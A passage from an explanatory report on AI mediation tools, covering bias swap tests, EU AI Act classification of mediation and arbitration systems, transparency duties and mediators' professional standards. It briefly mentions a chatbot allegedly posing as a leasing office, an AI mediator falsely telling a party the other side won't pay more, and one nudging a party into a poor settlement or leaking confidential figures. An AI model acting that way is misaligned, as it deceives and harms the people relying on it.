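- It may help her write a better summary than she could have written alone, before John knows there is a case.

Swap tests could separate these effects. A tester could change who appears as the applicant in one test, and in another keep Jane as the applicant and change only the category from "damage" to "access", then check which facts, questions and proposed payments changed.

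Such a test would still not measure how reading Jane's summary before he writes affects John. To find out, a service could randomly assign some real cases to a different form, on which both people describe the problem in their own words before either sees the other's answer or anyone picks a category. It could then compare how many respondents reply, how often settlements include an issue the respondent raised, and how often each side keeps the agreement.

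None of the services described here seems to have published either kind of test, or reported settlement terms and compliance separately for claimants and respondents. Dyspute.ai's separate private chats come closest to the second kind, but the company introduced them for all cases, so there is no comparison group.

Separate accounts also have drawbacks. John would have to describe a dispute he may never have heard of, and he can't properly answer Jane's accusations until he knows what they are. A brief notice ("Jane has opened a case about a leak in the flat and is asking for money") would probably be enough to start with, as long as he can read her full account before he agrees to anything.

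### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act reserves its most demanding obligations, including risk management, testing, technical documentation and human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that helps judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and AI used "in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution (ADR), meaning methods of settling disputes outside court. Recital 61, an explanatory passage in the Act, limits the ADR part to proceedings whose outcomes "produce legal effects for the parties".

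This limit excludes most AI mediation. The European Commission published draft guidance on the high-risk list in May 2026, and Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) explains what it means for alternative dispute resolution (ADR). The draft names mediation as a form of ADR, but AI used in mediation will typically not count as high-risk because the outcome doesn't bind the parties by itself. AI used in arbitration usually will, since an award is enforceable. The classification depends on national law, and could be less clear in a country that gives mediated settlements special legal force.

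The distinction closely follows the definition of mediation, but a mediator can do more harm than it implies. If an AI mediator nudges Jane into settling for $50 when a tribunal would have awarded her $400, she loses as much as she would from a bad arbitration award. Her signature will usually create a contract, even though the mediator's proposal wasn't binding. The better argument for lighter rules is that she could have refused, but that is true only if she knew enough and didn't feel pressured.

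This part of the Act also excludes tools that belong to one side. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) state that systems for parties and their lawyers don't qualify, because parties and lawyers aren't acting on behalf of a court. Jane's private adviser and a landlord's chatbot would both be excluded. So would a tool that only searches for legal texts, though one that draws legal conclusions from them for a judge would probably be covered.

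The European Commission also gives examples of court software, which its draft suggests can guide ADR too.

| What the AI system does | How the Commission treats it |
|---|---|
| Drafts decisions in small claims | High-risk |
| Picks precedents for the facts of a case and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt, as a narrow or preparatory task |
| Sorts claims and also recommends whether to admit them | No exemption |
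| Explains procedure and deadlines to visitors on a court's website | Outside this category |
| Transcribes a hearing | Outside this category |

The exemption for sorting claims could plausibly also cover intake software that decides whether the leak is a dispute about damage or about access. That decision shapes what everyone discusses next, whereas deciding whether a case concerns contract or inheritance law is usually harmless clerical work.

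Even the high-risk rules won't apply to systems on this list until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a system already on the market by then must comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private arbitration body that launches an AI tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid these duties for years by leaving its design mostly unchanged.

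*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI took effect on 2 August 2026, unaffected by the delay to the high-risk rules. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission issued guidance on the transparency duties shortly before that date. A landlord's chatbot in Europe that wrote to tenants as the leasing office, as Olivia allegedly did, would probably break this rule. But a properly labelled chatbot could still promise an extension that the landlord then ignores. The rule also probably doesn't cover a message that a chatbot writes for Jane and she sends to John, because John is dealing with Jane.

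In the workplace, the Act separately lists AI as high-risk if it monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour or helps to decide on promotion and dismissal. A mediator that only helps two colleagues talk would probably fall outside this category, but one that also reports to management on how cooperative each of them was might not. The Act also bans most systems that infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, so an AI mediator could not lawfully watch a video call for signs of distress. This ban protects employees from surveillance but also removes one way to notice that someone is frightened.

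These rules don't specifically require a swap test. Orrick notes that the 2026 amendments let more developers process sensitive personal data to detect bias, when strictly necessary, but don't require them to look for it. Developers would rarely need that permission to test a mediator, because they can learn a good deal without using anyone's personal data by inventing disputes and swapping the names and roles.

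### What mediators' own rules add

Professional rules apply directly to mediation, whether or not its outcome is binding. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* require impartiality and bar mediators from disclosing, directly or indirectly, what a party said in a private session unless that party consents.

An AI mediator that drafts proposals from private chats can find it hard to avoid "indirectly" disclosing what people told it. Suppose Jane tells it in confidence that she would take $200, John says he could pay up to $400, and it proposes $210. John may guess that the figure is close to Jane's minimum, even though the AI didn't quote her. A developer could have the system ask permission before it uses each sensitive fact, as a human mediator normally would, instead of relying on a general consent form that people click through at the start.

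The Virginia Judicial System's guidance on disclosure and informed consent addresses technology directly. It would bar a mediator from secretly pasting both parties' accounts into ChatGPT and presenting its suggestion as the mediator's own, but not from using a biased tool that the mediator had disclosed in good faith. A respondent can hardly give informed consent to a system when nobody has published how it treats respondents.

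If Adri falsely told Jane that John would not go higher, and the lawyer supervising the mediation never read the message, it is unclear who would be at fault under the American Bar Association's opinion on misleading statements. The Family Mediation Council's 2026 guidance is for mediators, so it does not cover two parents who start a shared chat without one.

All these rules bind people, mostly members of a profession. If a company offers the public a fully automated mediator, there may be no person for a professional body to discipline. Dyspute.ai's decision to sell through mediation providers helps because it puts a person with professional duties in charge of each case. Jackson also says the company trained Adri on standards from the American Bar Association, the arbitration and mediation company JAMS and the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution. Training a model on a duty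 of impartiality is a sensible start, but it can't show that the model meets that duty.

Professional bodies could close part of this gap without waiting for new laws by telling their members to use an AI mediator only if its developer publishes swap tests and reports outcomes for claimants and respondents separately. Mediation providers are Dyspute.ai's customers, so they have much more leverage to demand this than a tenant disputing a $300 deposit.
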